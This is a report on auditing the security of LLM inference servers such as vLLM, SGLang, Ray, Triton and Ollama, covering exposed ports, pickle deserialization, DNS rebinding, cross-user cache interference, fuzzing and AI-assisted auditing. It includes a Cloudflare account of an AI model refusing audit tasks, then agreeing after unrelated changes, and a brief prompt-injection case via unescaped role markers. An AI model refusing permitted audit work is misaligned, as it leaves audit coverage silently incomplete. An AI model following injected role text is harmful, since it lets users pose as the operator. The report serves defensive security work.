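Ray is the clearest example of cluster software that has been attacked. In August 2026 CISA listed the Ray vulnerability CVE-2025-62593 as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers could reach Ray through a developer's web browser. The developer only had to visit a malicious page or load a compromised advertisement.

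The method is called DNS rebinding. A browser normally stops a page from reading data from other sites, which it distinguishes by name. The attacker serves a page from a domain and then changes the domain's network address to that of the developer's own computer. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page's script talk to Ray. Ray was meant to block browsers by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header started with "Mozilla", but attackers could get around this check through Firefox and Safari. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw. A local service can defend against DNS rebinding by requiring a secret token and rejecting requests addressed to an unfamiliar host name.

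The Ray attacks undermine the assumption that a service is safe if it listens only on the local machine. SC Media reports that attackers could also use the flaw against Ray on neighbouring machines. However, the attacks mainly involved developers' machines, so they do not show that intruders commonly move through production clusters.

On this evidence, vLLM's developers are right that operators need isolated networks. Their argument about speed is strong for large arrays but weak as a defence of pickle, because messages that register a worker or acknowledge a transfer are small, and several projects replaced pickle with JSON or MessagePack without having to encrypt their bulk traffic. Developers can reasonably rely on the operator's network to protect the arrays while making sure that no internal message can run code or bypass a memory check.

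### How an auditor tests the boundary

The auditor needs a running cluster with every feature the operator uses turned on, because disaggregation, cache sharing and RPC may each open further ports. On each machine, the auditor lists the listening ports and the address each one is bound to, then compares them with the settings. In the PyNcclPipe case, only this comparison would have revealed the problem.

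These are some of the channels to look for:

| Channel | Usual port | Default address | Authentication | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, KV cache transfer | 14579 | Local machine | None by default | Depend on the cache software |
| vLLM, coordination of engine copies | 29500 | Local machine, but PyTorch may listen more widely | None | PyTorch's own, unencrypted |
| vLLM, optional gRPC service | Chosen by the operator | Same as the web front end | None | gRPC |
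| LMCache, shared mode | 5555 | Local machine | None in the versions with the flaw | Included pickle before 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp RPC server | 50052 | Check on the running machine | None | Binary structures with memory addresses |

If the operator opens vLLM's web front end to the internet, the gRPC service listens on the same public address, and only a firewall prevents outsiders from connecting to it.

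Next, the auditor tries to connect to each port from several places: the internet, another machine in the cluster, an unrelated machine on the company's network, and any container that runs code written by the model. A port closed to the internet may be open to the other three locations. The auditor should also inspect the example configurations the operator copied, since LMCache's example was less safe than its defaults.

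For every port that accepts connections, the auditor reads the code from where bytes arrive to where the server acts on them. Authentication has to come before decoding, and a type check is too late once pickle has loaded the message. Searching for recv_pyobj and pickle.loads finds the obvious cases, but the auditor also has to follow any wrappers around them. For binary formats, the auditor looks for values, such as zero, that make the server skip a check.

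The auditor can often confirm a pickle flaw without sending any code, by sending a few bytes that are not valid pickle. If the bytes reach the decoder, they produce a recognisable error in the server's log. If this happens even when the sender has no key, it also confirms that authentication is missing. It is best to do this on a test cluster, since the bytes may crash a badly written server.

The auditor also looks for request fields that contain a network address and checks whether the server connects to it. A harmless listener on a test machine is enough to show this, just as it is enough to show server-side request forgery through image links.

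An audit report should state the conditions under which a severity score applies. JFrog's score of 9.8 for LMCache applies to a server on a routable address, and other machines cannot connect to a server that uses the default address. If the port is open only to four worker machines, the auditor should name those machines, describe what an intruder on any of them could do, and recommend the software fix even if the firewall is configured correctly.

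## Can tests that look for crashes find leaks between users?

A firewall keeps outsiders away from a cluster, but it doesn't separate two customers whose requests it allows through. The server has to keep the customers' data separate while it processes their requests together. If it doesn't, one customer's answer may be wrong or contain another's text, possibly without a crash or an error message.

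Auditors disagree about how to test for leaks between users. Some think the standard methods are enough: fuzzing the parsers with a sanitizer, reviewing the code that manages shared memory, and leaving odd answers to the developers' ordinary quality tests. Others think a shared server also needs tests in which several clients send requests at once and the tester varies the timing.

### How requests come to share data

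vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks, each covering a fixed number of tokens. When a request ends, its blocks return to a pool for later requests to use.

Prompts that begin with the same text can also share blocks. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the server identifies a block by a hash of its tokens and all the tokens before it, and reuses the block when a new prompt has the same beginning. vLLM's developers write that this "won't change model outputs", which a tester can check.

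Ordinary code review can find some flaws in this scheme. In early 2025 russellb (2025), in *[Core] Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching*, pointed out that vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, and that Python 3.12 had made the hash of the empty value None a predictable constant. This made it easier for an attacker to write a prompt whose hash matched that of a different prompt, so that vLLM would answer from a cache built for other text. Starting the hash calculation from a value that outsiders cannot predict fixes this. Finding the flaw required knowledge of Python but no special timing.

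Other flaws depend on the order of events. A proposed change to vLLM describes one in the scheduler, which finds a cached block for one request but marks it as in use slightly later. In between, the scheduler can give the same block to a second request, which overwrites it with its own data. The first request then reads the second one's data. The block is a valid part of the cache throughout, so a sanitizer has no invalid access to report. The proposed fix marks the block as in use as soon as the scheduler finds it, but the project had not merged the change by June 2026.

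### A study of 929 bugs

Liu and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how often inference servers fail without crashing. They collected closed bug reports from the GitHub pages of llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, as of 1 December 2024. They drew a random sample for each engine from the 2,488 candidates and removed reports that were not bugs, which left 929.

Two researchers used half of these to develop a list of symptoms and causes, then each classified the other half separately to test it. They agreed almost perfectly on symptoms. The labelling took more than 500 hours of work.

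| Symptom | All stages | While serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| A feature that does not work | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Silent error | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

The symptoms total more than 929 because a few bugs had more than one. Of these symptoms, 35% were something other than a crash. Among bugs that appeared while the engine was serving a model, the share without a crash rises to 45%. In the other stages, installing the engine and converting models, nearly everything that goes wrong is a crash.

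That is a good reason not to rely on crashes alone, but it is weak evidence about leaks, because most of these bugs affected only the person who reported them. Of the more than 1,000 causes Liu and colleagues identified, 39 were mistakes in handling concurrent work and 11 were mistakes in managing the cache. In one of the 39, llama.cpp kept a setting for choosing the next word in a single variable that all its workers shared, so they overwrote one another's values. Giving each worker its own copy prevents this.

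The sample probably undercounts leaks, because it includes only problems that somebody noticed. A user who receives a fluent but wrong answer usually blames the model, and has no way to know that another user's request affected the answer.

Liu and colleagues also listed signs of faulty output that a program can look for: garbled characters, incoherent text, answers that differ when all randomness is off, abnormal length and repetition. They tested llama.cpp for these signs and for crashes, and found two new bugs. One caused a crash, and the other gave answers of the wrong length.

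### A fuzzer for several users at once

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer built to look for such failures. Like a file fuzzer, it mutates inputs and keeps the interesting ones, but each input is a trace, a timed list of events from several clients. GRIEF evaluates traces by response times, results, memory use and KV cache activity instead of code coverage.

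An event in a trace can send a request, cancel one, drop the connection or wait. Each request has its own identifier, so a later event can cancel it, and each belongs to a prompt family. Requests in the same family have identical text, so GRIEF can send the same prompt alone, alongside other requests or with a different LoRA adapter, and any change in the answer must come from something other than the prompt. GRIEF generates the prompts with a shared beginning and an ending specific to each family, which lets it control which requests can share cached blocks.

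It changes traces in three ways:

- Timing mutations keep the same events but move them, so that two requests which ran one after the other now overlap.
- Event mutations add, remove or alter events. A cancellation halfway through an answer, for example, tests whether the server cleans up properly.
- Splicing joins parts of different traces. GRIEF often chooses a part that fills the cache and follows it with one that puts the cache under pressure.

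After each trace, GRIEF runs quick checks for timeouts, stalls, very slow first tokens, damaged answers and cache memory that the server never gets back. A failed check only marks the trace as suspicious. Busy servers often behave oddly, so GRIEF reruns the trace under controlled conditions before it reports anything.

### Telling a fault from a near-tie

Comparing answers is hard even with randomness turned off, because the same prompt can still produce different answers. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The batch size can affect which GPU kernel the server runs, and therefore the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny change can reverse which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

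GRIEF deals with this by asking the server for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its candidate tokens. It finds the first position where the original answer and the replay differ, then calculates, from the replay's figures:

Δ = log P(replay's token) − log P(original token)

If the original token is among the replay's top candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. Otherwise it treats the difference as real.

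Suppose the tolerance is 0.2. In one case, the replay gives its own token a probability of 0.41 and the original token 0.39. Δ is then about 0.05, and GRIEF dismisses the case because rounding could easily have reversed the order of the two tokens. In another case, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.02, so Δ is about 3.8. Rounding is very unlikely to account for such a large difference, so something else probably changed the calculation.

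GRIEF can also track the blocks in the KV cache directly. This can reveal, for instance, that requests using different adapters have wrongly shared a block, even if no answer has changed yet. GRIEF reports such a structural fault only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns, rounded up, which means four out of five.

The two-thirds rule keeps developers from investigating noise, but it also discards rare faults. If a fault appears in one run out of five, the chance of seeing it at least four times in five reruns is about 0.7%. An attacker who can send thousands of requests would still find such a fault useful. Tokarev and Itach had even partial success exploiting llama.cpp's idle-server flaw in only about one attempt in 100, so that flaw would almost never pass such a test.

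### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small 0.5-billion-parameter model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed ten, and two CVE numbers. Their breakdown by class includes only 13, and the appendix does not account for the other two.

| Class | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
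| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The slowdown that Zhao and colleagues studied most closely needed only one client, sending one valid request at a time to vLLM. Before the attack, the eight other clients using the server waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for a first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase in the delay, although these medians give about 1,554. Response times returned to normal when the attack stopped.

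The cause was extra CPU work that the request added to the loop that drives the engine for all users, not an ordinary queue behind a long job. A trace showed the operating system repeatedly suspending that loop while the GPU sat idle between tasks. Fairer scheduling inside vLLM would not have helped, because the scheduler could not run either. A lasting fix has to limit how much work one request can add to the shared loop.

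NVD's *CVE-2026-9540 Detail* describes what is probably this flaw and notes that a proposed fix is awaiting acceptance. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) credits the same reporter who is credited for the CVE that Zhao and colleagues name as theirs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* rates the flaw moderate and advises operators to restrict network access, which does not stop an attacker who is a paying customer.

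In SGLang, GRIEF found a crash within about two minutes, using requests for the plain model and for several LoRA adapters. SGLang accepted each request on its own, but when they competed for memory at the same time, the scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters that were loaded. The scheduler then assembled a batch that broke a rule in the adapter code, and the whole server stopped. The log was of little help because the server had kept answering other requests normally before it failed. The fix is to keep the scheduler's list consistent with the loaded adapters, and to reject a bad batch without stopping the server.

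OSV's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) rates what appears to be the same crash at a severity of only 2.9 and describes it as difficult to exploit. That seems inconsistent with the researchers' replay, which usually crashed a fresh server on the first attempt, though a busy production server may be less predictable.

Zhao and colleagues tested for contaminated answers with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and school mathematics problems with known solutions. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the flaw. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits, and the model has to give the total. It correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Alongside the triggering request it answered 63 every time, in fluent sentences that left out the 24. In another problem it first gave a wrong answer, 3,200, and then worked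 out the correct one, 1,240.

A third example is less convincing. The model calculated the right answer, 20, but kept checking its work until the output ended abruptly, and the scoring program scored a 40 from the working as the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues don't report what share of the problems changed.

### Leaked data or rounding?

The contaminated answers are the most serious and most disputed finding. *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, by Zyz3366 (2026), who reported the flaw, explains that vLLM returns cache blocks to the pool without clearing them. A later request could then use data left by an earlier one, and one user's conversation might "appear verbatim" in another's answer.

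VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers, published the report as CVE-2026-7141 in April 2026. The original entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail*, recommended a patch. By 25 August, VulDB had marked the flaw as disputed, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026). The patch had not fixed the problem, and a third party suggested that the answers differed only because of harmless rounding in batches of different shapes. The dispute was still open in late October, when OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) last changed.

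The patch's failure counts against Zyz3366's explanation, because the patch cleared the recycled blocks, which should have stopped the wrong answers if leftover data had caused them. But the patch may have missed some blocks. In *[Bugfix][V1] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec to fix non-deterministic output*, ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org found a second mistake that would exclude certain types of model from the clearing, and proposed a fix for both mistakes. Clearing the blocks reduced throughput by roughly 2% to 5%. The proposal reports that GRIEF's traces still changed the answers on an unpatched server, but not whether the new fix prevents this.

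One of Zhao and colleagues' own experiments also fits rounding better than a leak. They replaced the triggering prompt with a repeated marker string and then with a long series of digits, and the victim's wrong answer was identical each time. If data from the triggering request had leaked, changing its text should have changed the wrong answer. Rounding depends on the shape of the batch, not on the other prompt's text. Data left by some earlier request could still explain the result if that data was the same in every run.

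In two of the paper's three printed examples, the normal and changed answers begin with the same words and then diverge at an ordinary choice of wording, such as "times" or "multiplied by", which a near-tie in probability could cause. In the third, the changed answer opens with the wrong total of 3,200, and the two differ almost from the start. GRIEF's log-probability rule is meant to remove near-ties, but the paper does not give the probabilities where the answers diverge, so readers cannot check whether it did.

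However, the answers stayed stable when the victim ran alongside a normal request. Rounding could explain this too if the normal and triggering requests had different lengths, but the paper does not report whether their lengths matched. The paper also reports that developers reproduced the fault and accepted it as genuine.

A related report strengthens the case that vLLM can mix up users' data. parasol-aser, in *[Bugfix] Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, reported that simultaneous prompts of different lengths produced up to seven different answers in 20 runs. vLLM keeps a table of which memory blocks belong to each request. When a short request took over a row from a longer one, old block numbers stayed at the end of the row, and some could point to another active request's data. The proposed fix sets the unused part of the row to zero.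 The diagnosis is still based on reading the code, and the project had not accepted the fix by June 2026.

The user who first reported the problem had ruled out rounding, according to parasol-aser, because the answers still varied in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. This mode is meant to make an answer independent of the batch around it, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* recommends it for testing and validation. But it may not remove every rounding difference. When Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested its initial version on several small models in *Batch-invariance*, batching still changed the output of all of them. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes a similar problem that vLLM's developers had with one of their own tests in 2026. Two ways of generating an answer should have given identical text in this mode but sometimes didn't on one type of GPU, and the developers had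 to consider both a scheduling bug and a failure of the mode itself.

Zhao and colleagues report no run in batch-invariant mode. Their mathematics tests would be a good place to try it, because they use Qwen3-8B, the model on which the mode's developers first claimed success. Another useful experiment would be a control in which the neighbouring request has the same length and timing as the triggering one but does not cause cache blocks to be reused. Without these results, the published evidence shows that a neighbour's request can change another user's answer, but not that any of the neighbour's data reached that answer.

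### Objections to the wider claim

GRIEF's main campaigns used a tiny model. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes the failures more telling, because a small model on a fast GPU leaves the server far from overloaded. Their argument is convincing for the slowdown and the crash, which arose in scheduling code that larger models also use. It is less convincing for changed answers, because Yang and colleagues saw batching alter the output of every small model they tried. Large models also run across several GPUs, a setup GRIEF has not tested.

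The campaigns covered only two engines. Liu and colleagues found very similar proportions of each symptom across the five engines they studied, which makes it plausible that other engines have comparable faults. But Triton, llama.cpp and Ollama manage requests differently, and GRIEF would need a new adapter layer for each.

Many of the findings could be seen as ordinary reliability bugs. Six of the 13 in the breakdown affect only speed or availability, and llama.cpp's security policy would exclude such bugs. Zhao and colleagues respond that an unprivileged client can trigger them deliberately and degrade the service for other users. That is a security problem for a public service with competing customers, but it may not be one for a single team on a private server.

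An attacker probably could not control a leak, either. Zhao and colleagues concede that their attacker cannot choose a victim, see private data or force a particular wrong answer. They claim only interference, which still matters if people rely on the answers but does not let the attacker read another user's prompts.

### What the standard tests lack

A fuzzer can miss these problems because of its inputs or its oracle, the check that decides whether a test has failed. Finding the SGLang crash required new inputs but no new oracle, because any crash detector would have noticed it once somebody sent the right mixture of requests. The same is true of a vLLM flaw described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, where several requests together can make the server produce a token number outside the model's vocabulary, which stops the engine for every client. Checking the number before using it would prevent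 the crash. To detect the slowdown, a tester also needs to time other clients' requests, which is easy. Only the changed answers require a comparison between runs, and those results are the hardest to interpret.

Auditors can find some leaks, like the one in llama.cpp's saved conversations, without a fuzzer or careful timing. An auditor with little time should look for these first by creating two accounts, putting a unique marker in one account's prompts, and searching for it in everything the other account can retrieve. Rounding cannot cause the marker to appear there.

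With more time, the auditor can send a fixed set of prompts alone and then among other traffic, using batch-invariant mode if the server has it. They should first confirm that harmless traffic of the same shape leaves the answers unchanged on that model and GPU. When an answer changes, it helps to save the log-probabilities and the exact timing of all the requests, since the developers will need both to find the cause.

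## How much does a finished audit prove?

An auditor who searches one account for a marker from another and finds nothing will report that the test found no leak. A client may take this to mean that there is no leak. Practitioners disagree about how far the test result supports that conclusion. Some treat a clean report as real evidence of safety, because skilled people looked for serious flaws and found none. Others regard it as a record of what a few people tried in limited time.

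Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that 80% of servers of a certain kind have a serious flaw, and that an audit finds such a flaw, if there is one, with probability *d*. After a clean report, the chance that the server has a serious flaw anyway is:

0.8 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (0.8 × (1 − *d*) + 0.2)

If *d* is 0.9, the chance falls from 80% to 29%, so the report is strong evidence. If *d* is 0.2, the chance falls only to 76%. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about the size of *d*. Auditors rarely know *d*, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real server.

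### Four hours for each project

In late 2024 and early 2025, before their Kubeflow audit, Korczynski and Korczynski reviewed 25 popular open-source AI projects. Their review shows how little a short audit can rule out. It covered four projects that serve models (LangServe, GPT4All, llama.cpp and Ollama) but not Triton, vLLM or SGLang.

The reviewers spent four hours reading each project's code, 100 hours in all, and looked mainly for critical flaws and flaws specific to language models. They found ten of the language-model flaws. In one, an application pasted a user's text into a longer prompt without first removing any markers that separate ordinary messages from system instructions, so a user could write text that the model treated as an instruction from the operator. The fix is to remove or escape those markers in anything a user supplies.

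They also added fuzzing to one project written in a language without automatic memory management, and connected it to OSS-Fuzz to run continuously. The fuzzers have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. The fuzzers ran for far longer than four hours, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. But the result of the manual review alone gave no sign that so many bugs remained.

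The reviewers recorded how each project looked after its own security, too.

| Practice before the review | Projects, of 25 |
|---|---|
| No static analysis for security | 19 |
| Static analysis on every change | 1 |
| Some fuzz tests | 2 |
| Continuous fuzzing | 0 |
| No security policy | 16 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 20 |
| Two maintainers consistently approve every change | 0 |

Of the 25 projects, 13 had published at least one CVE in the previous two years. The other 12 had published none, but the reviewers found no sign that anyone had done security work on them, so the lack of CVEs is not evidence that they were secure.

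Korczynski and Korczynski did not say which projects had the flaws they found, to protect the projects while the flaws were being fixed. Ollama's users therefore cannot tell from the review whether Ollama had any of the flaws.

### Seven attacks on Triton

Auditors seldom get an independent check on their work, but NVIDIA's engineers got one at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2025. Before the contest, four engineers searched Triton and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, and found more than 20 bugs. Outside teams then attacked Triton on stage.

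Ventuzelo and Benazzouz list seven attempts. One was a full success, in which Qrious Secure won $30,000 with a chain of four bugs (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). Four others worked and earned $15,000 each, but they used flaws that NVIDIA already knew about, which the organisers call collisions. Two attempts failed. Trend Micro, the security company behind the contest, elsewhere counts nine attempts and eight successes, but the daily results support the lower figures. Both counts include only one entry that was new to NVIDIA.

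NVIDIA's engineers had already found the flaws behind four of the five working attacks, which suggests that they had looked in the right places. But the company had not yet released fixes, so anyone running Triton was still exposed. The engineers had also missed a way to take over the server, even though they had full knowledge of the product, a known deadline and a good reason to hurry.

The two failures are weak evidence that Triton resisted attack. Childs records that Wiz's team could not get its exploit working within the time allowed on 15 May, a limit that attackers outside the contest don't face. On the same day, Wiz's researchers reported to NVIDIA the chain of flaws that began with a private name in an error message.

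### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If most of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture–recapture, can also be used for bugs. If one team finds *n*₁ bugs, a second team finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is:

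*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

NVIDIA's engineers found about 20 bugs in Triton. Five contest attacks on it worked, and four of them used bugs that NVIDIA had also found. This overlap gives an estimate of 20 × 5 ÷ 4 = 25 bugs in total. Together, the engineers and contestants had found about 21, so about four would remain.

This calculation offers little reassurance because its two counts aren't comparable. The 20 includes bugs in the Container Toolkit, and the five are attacks, not individual bugs; Qrious Secure's attack used four. It is also unclear from the published results whether the four teams with collisions all used the same flaw or four different ones, and the result depends heavily on this.

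| What counts as a contest finding | Contest findings | Already known to NVIDIA | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each working attack | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| Each bug, if the four collisions used different ones | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Each bug, if the four collisions used the same one | 5 | 1 | 100 |

The last two rows assume that all four bugs in the winning chain were new to NVIDIA and that each collision involved a single bug.

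Better counts would not fix the estimate, because the method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. According to Trend Micro, contestants in the AI category had to run their own code on the target, so they had no reason to enter a bug that only crashed Triton or leaked data between users. They also needed only one working attack, so a sensible team would pick the easiest. NVIDIA's engineers were likely to find the easiest bugs too, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too small.

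The sample is also tiny. Suppose Triton had 50 equally findable bugs, NVIDIA knew of 20, and contestants found five distinct bugs at random. There would be about an 8% chance that NVIDIA already knew of at least four of the five. So even under ideal conditions, these results could not confidently rule out a total twice the estimate.

NVIDIA has continued to disclose flaws in Triton since the contest. Trail of Bits reported one that had existed for more than five years, so the engineers could in principle have found it. Later code may have introduced others.

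A small overlap between two audits is more informative than a large one. If two teams examine the same code and report almost entirely different flaws, many more probably remain unfound. If they report the same flaws, they may have found nearly everything, or they may have searched in the same way and missed the same flaws.

### Ollama, LM Studio and LiteLLM in 2026

Nobody attacked Ollama on stage at Pwn2Own in 2025, although it was on the list of targets. This was weak evidence that Ollama was secure, because FuzzingLabs had nearly finished an attack when a change to Ollama's code removed the flaw the attack relied on. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) explains that frequently updated software is an unattractive target because an attack that took weeks to develop may fail on the latest version.

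At the next contest, in May 2026, teams attacked three programs in the category for running models locally. LM Studio is a desktop application for running models, and LiteLLM is a proxy that gives applications one interface to many models. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and the following day's report give these results:

| Target | Attempts on stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 3 | One team used three new bugs, another used a mixture of new and known ones, and a third used only known ones. |
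| LM Studio | 2 | One team used a chain of five new bugs, and another used a single new bug. A third team withdrew. |
| Ollama | 1 | The team used two bugs, one of which was already known. |

All six attacks worked, which is strong evidence that each program had at least one serious flaw that its developers had not fixed. It does not mean that six random attackers would all succeed, because teams enter only when they think they have a working attack, and several withdrew from the contest.

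The LM Studio results also show why an audit's scope matters. LM Studio runs models with llama.cpp, but an audit of llama.cpp alone might not cover most of the risk. Both winning teams used code injection, and one also used server-side request forgery. These flaws are more typical of the application around an engine than of the engine's memory handling, though the published results do not give their exact locations.

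The organisers' accounts of the known Ollama bug differ. Childs reports a collision with an earlier attempt, while Trend Micro describes a flaw that was known but not yet patched. Either way, someone had found the flaw before the contest team used it, and Ollama's users did not yet have a fix.

A public record can lag months behind what researchers know. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz reported seven flaws in Ollama through huntr between October 2024 and February 2025, and several of the reports waited months for anyone to assess them. During that time, an operator who checked Ollama's CVE list would not have seen the flaws in those reports.

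### AI auditors and inference servers

Some auditors now use AI systems for much of the search, since these can read far more code than a person in the same time. If they find more of the existing flaws, a clean report should be stronger evidence that a server is secure. Trend Micro's researcher asked some of the 2026 contestants about their methods. All had used a language model at some stage. Many had used a coding agent to look for bugs, and all of those reported a high rate of false alarms.

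There is still little published evidence about AI auditors on inference servers. The clearest case concerns SGLang. Antiproof, the developer of an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, reported three flaws there in 2026:

| CVE | Root cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7301 | The scheduler for multimodal generation, which handles media as well as text, passed network messages to pickle. | Use a plain data format and authenticate the sender. |
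| CVE-2026-7302 | The server trusted the names of uploaded files, so a client could write outside the upload directory. | Choose the file name on the server and check the final path. |
| CVE-2026-7304 | An optional feature rebuilt a client's object with dill, a library that can run code while loading, as pickle can. | Let clients choose only from processors that the operator has installed. |

None of the three SGLang flaws requires an account to exploit. Antiproof says in *Find zero-days before attackers do* that its system discovered and validated them autonomously. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the flaws exist. It also notes that on 18 May there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied.

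Two of the three flaws are easy to spot, because a text search for calls to pickle and dill would list the lines. The result is therefore better evidence that AI can do routine auditing cheaply than that it can find what a careful person would miss. But SGLang is a popular server, and these flaws were still there after researchers had found other unsafe uses of pickle in it.

An AI tool has also found the flaw that leaked Ollama users' login tokens after a redirect. Fuzzing for crashes would miss this flaw. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz had reported it in December 2024, but while their report was pending, another company's AI static analysis tool produced an identical demonstration, and that company received credit for the CVE.

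Neither case shows how many flaws the tools overlooked. CERT/CC lists three SGLang flaws that are not among Antiproof's findings. In one, the code that updates a model's weights could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader. In another, a status endpoint returned API keys to callers. In the third, clients could make a server that ran without API keys send out its model's weights. Developers can fix these flaws by removing the fallback, leaving secrets out of the status response, and requiring an administrator's key for weight transfers.

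### Results on other software

Much more evidence comes from other kinds of program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic employees tested one of the company's own AI models. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and use a debugger. To keep copies of the model from repeatedly finding the same bug, they assigned each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded trivial ones.

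About 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let attackers crash machines remotely. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library for decoding video, cost roughly $10,000.

One of the FFmpeg flaws shows why years of fuzzing can miss a bug. The decoder divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table uses 16-bit numbers, and 65,535 means "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. If a frame has enough slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, and the decoder mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. A limit on the number of slices would prevent this. Fuzzing can miss the bug because real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and each extra slice runs the same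 code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer gets little sign of progress as the number rises.

AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* reports that the company's AI system discovered all 12 of the new flaws announced in OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, is among the most closely examined software libraries in the world. If it and OpenBSD still had such flaws after decades of expert attention, a few weeks' work on a server written since 2023 cannot have found everything.

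### Thirty thousand unchecked findings

AI auditors can also produce findings faster than people can check them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without an outside review, and 629 had been patched.

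Those firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates, and it would be unsafe to assume that 94.2% of them are real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from the security company Echo about an earlier set of figures. Echo said the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, so the rate may apply only to the best ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

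In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Maintainers have patched several hundred since the June post. Anthropic publishes the details of each finding after its disclosure period ends, but most findings remain private. None of the CVE records and GitHub advisories it had published by November concerned an inference server.

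The models are less reliable at rating the severity of bugs than at finding them. In September, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers assessed, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outside firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving exactly the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings in the November figures. The maintainers know how people deploy their software, and that can greatly change a rating. For example, Claude rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long tasks, as critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

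An AI model auditing an inference server could confirm a memory error in llama.cpp by running the program under AddressSanitizer, which Carlini and colleagues found very effective at weeding out false reports. But it could not tell from vLLM's source code whether an operator has put the internal ports behind a firewall. An auditor who uses AI therefore still needs a threat model, and the audit report should give the number of suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked.

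### When an AI auditor finds nothing

A model that reports no flaws may not have examined the relevant code. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes testing the model Mythos Preview on more than 50 of the company's own code repositories. Cloudflare's engineers estimate that one session of an ordinary coding agent usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository. They got better results by running about 50 agents at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one area. Other agents then tried to disprove each finding, and a further stage checked whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw.

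Cloudflare's engineers also found that the model sometimes refused a task and later agreed to it after an unrelated change. An auditor should log refusals along with the files that each agent read. Without that log, a file that the model refused to examine looks the same in the report as one in which it found nothing.

Tests of other models have produced mixed results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (April 2026) gave five models eight attempts at each of two flaws that Mythos Preview had found, one in each of the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. None of the models found either flaw reliably when given the whole source file and a simple prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given only the function that contained it.

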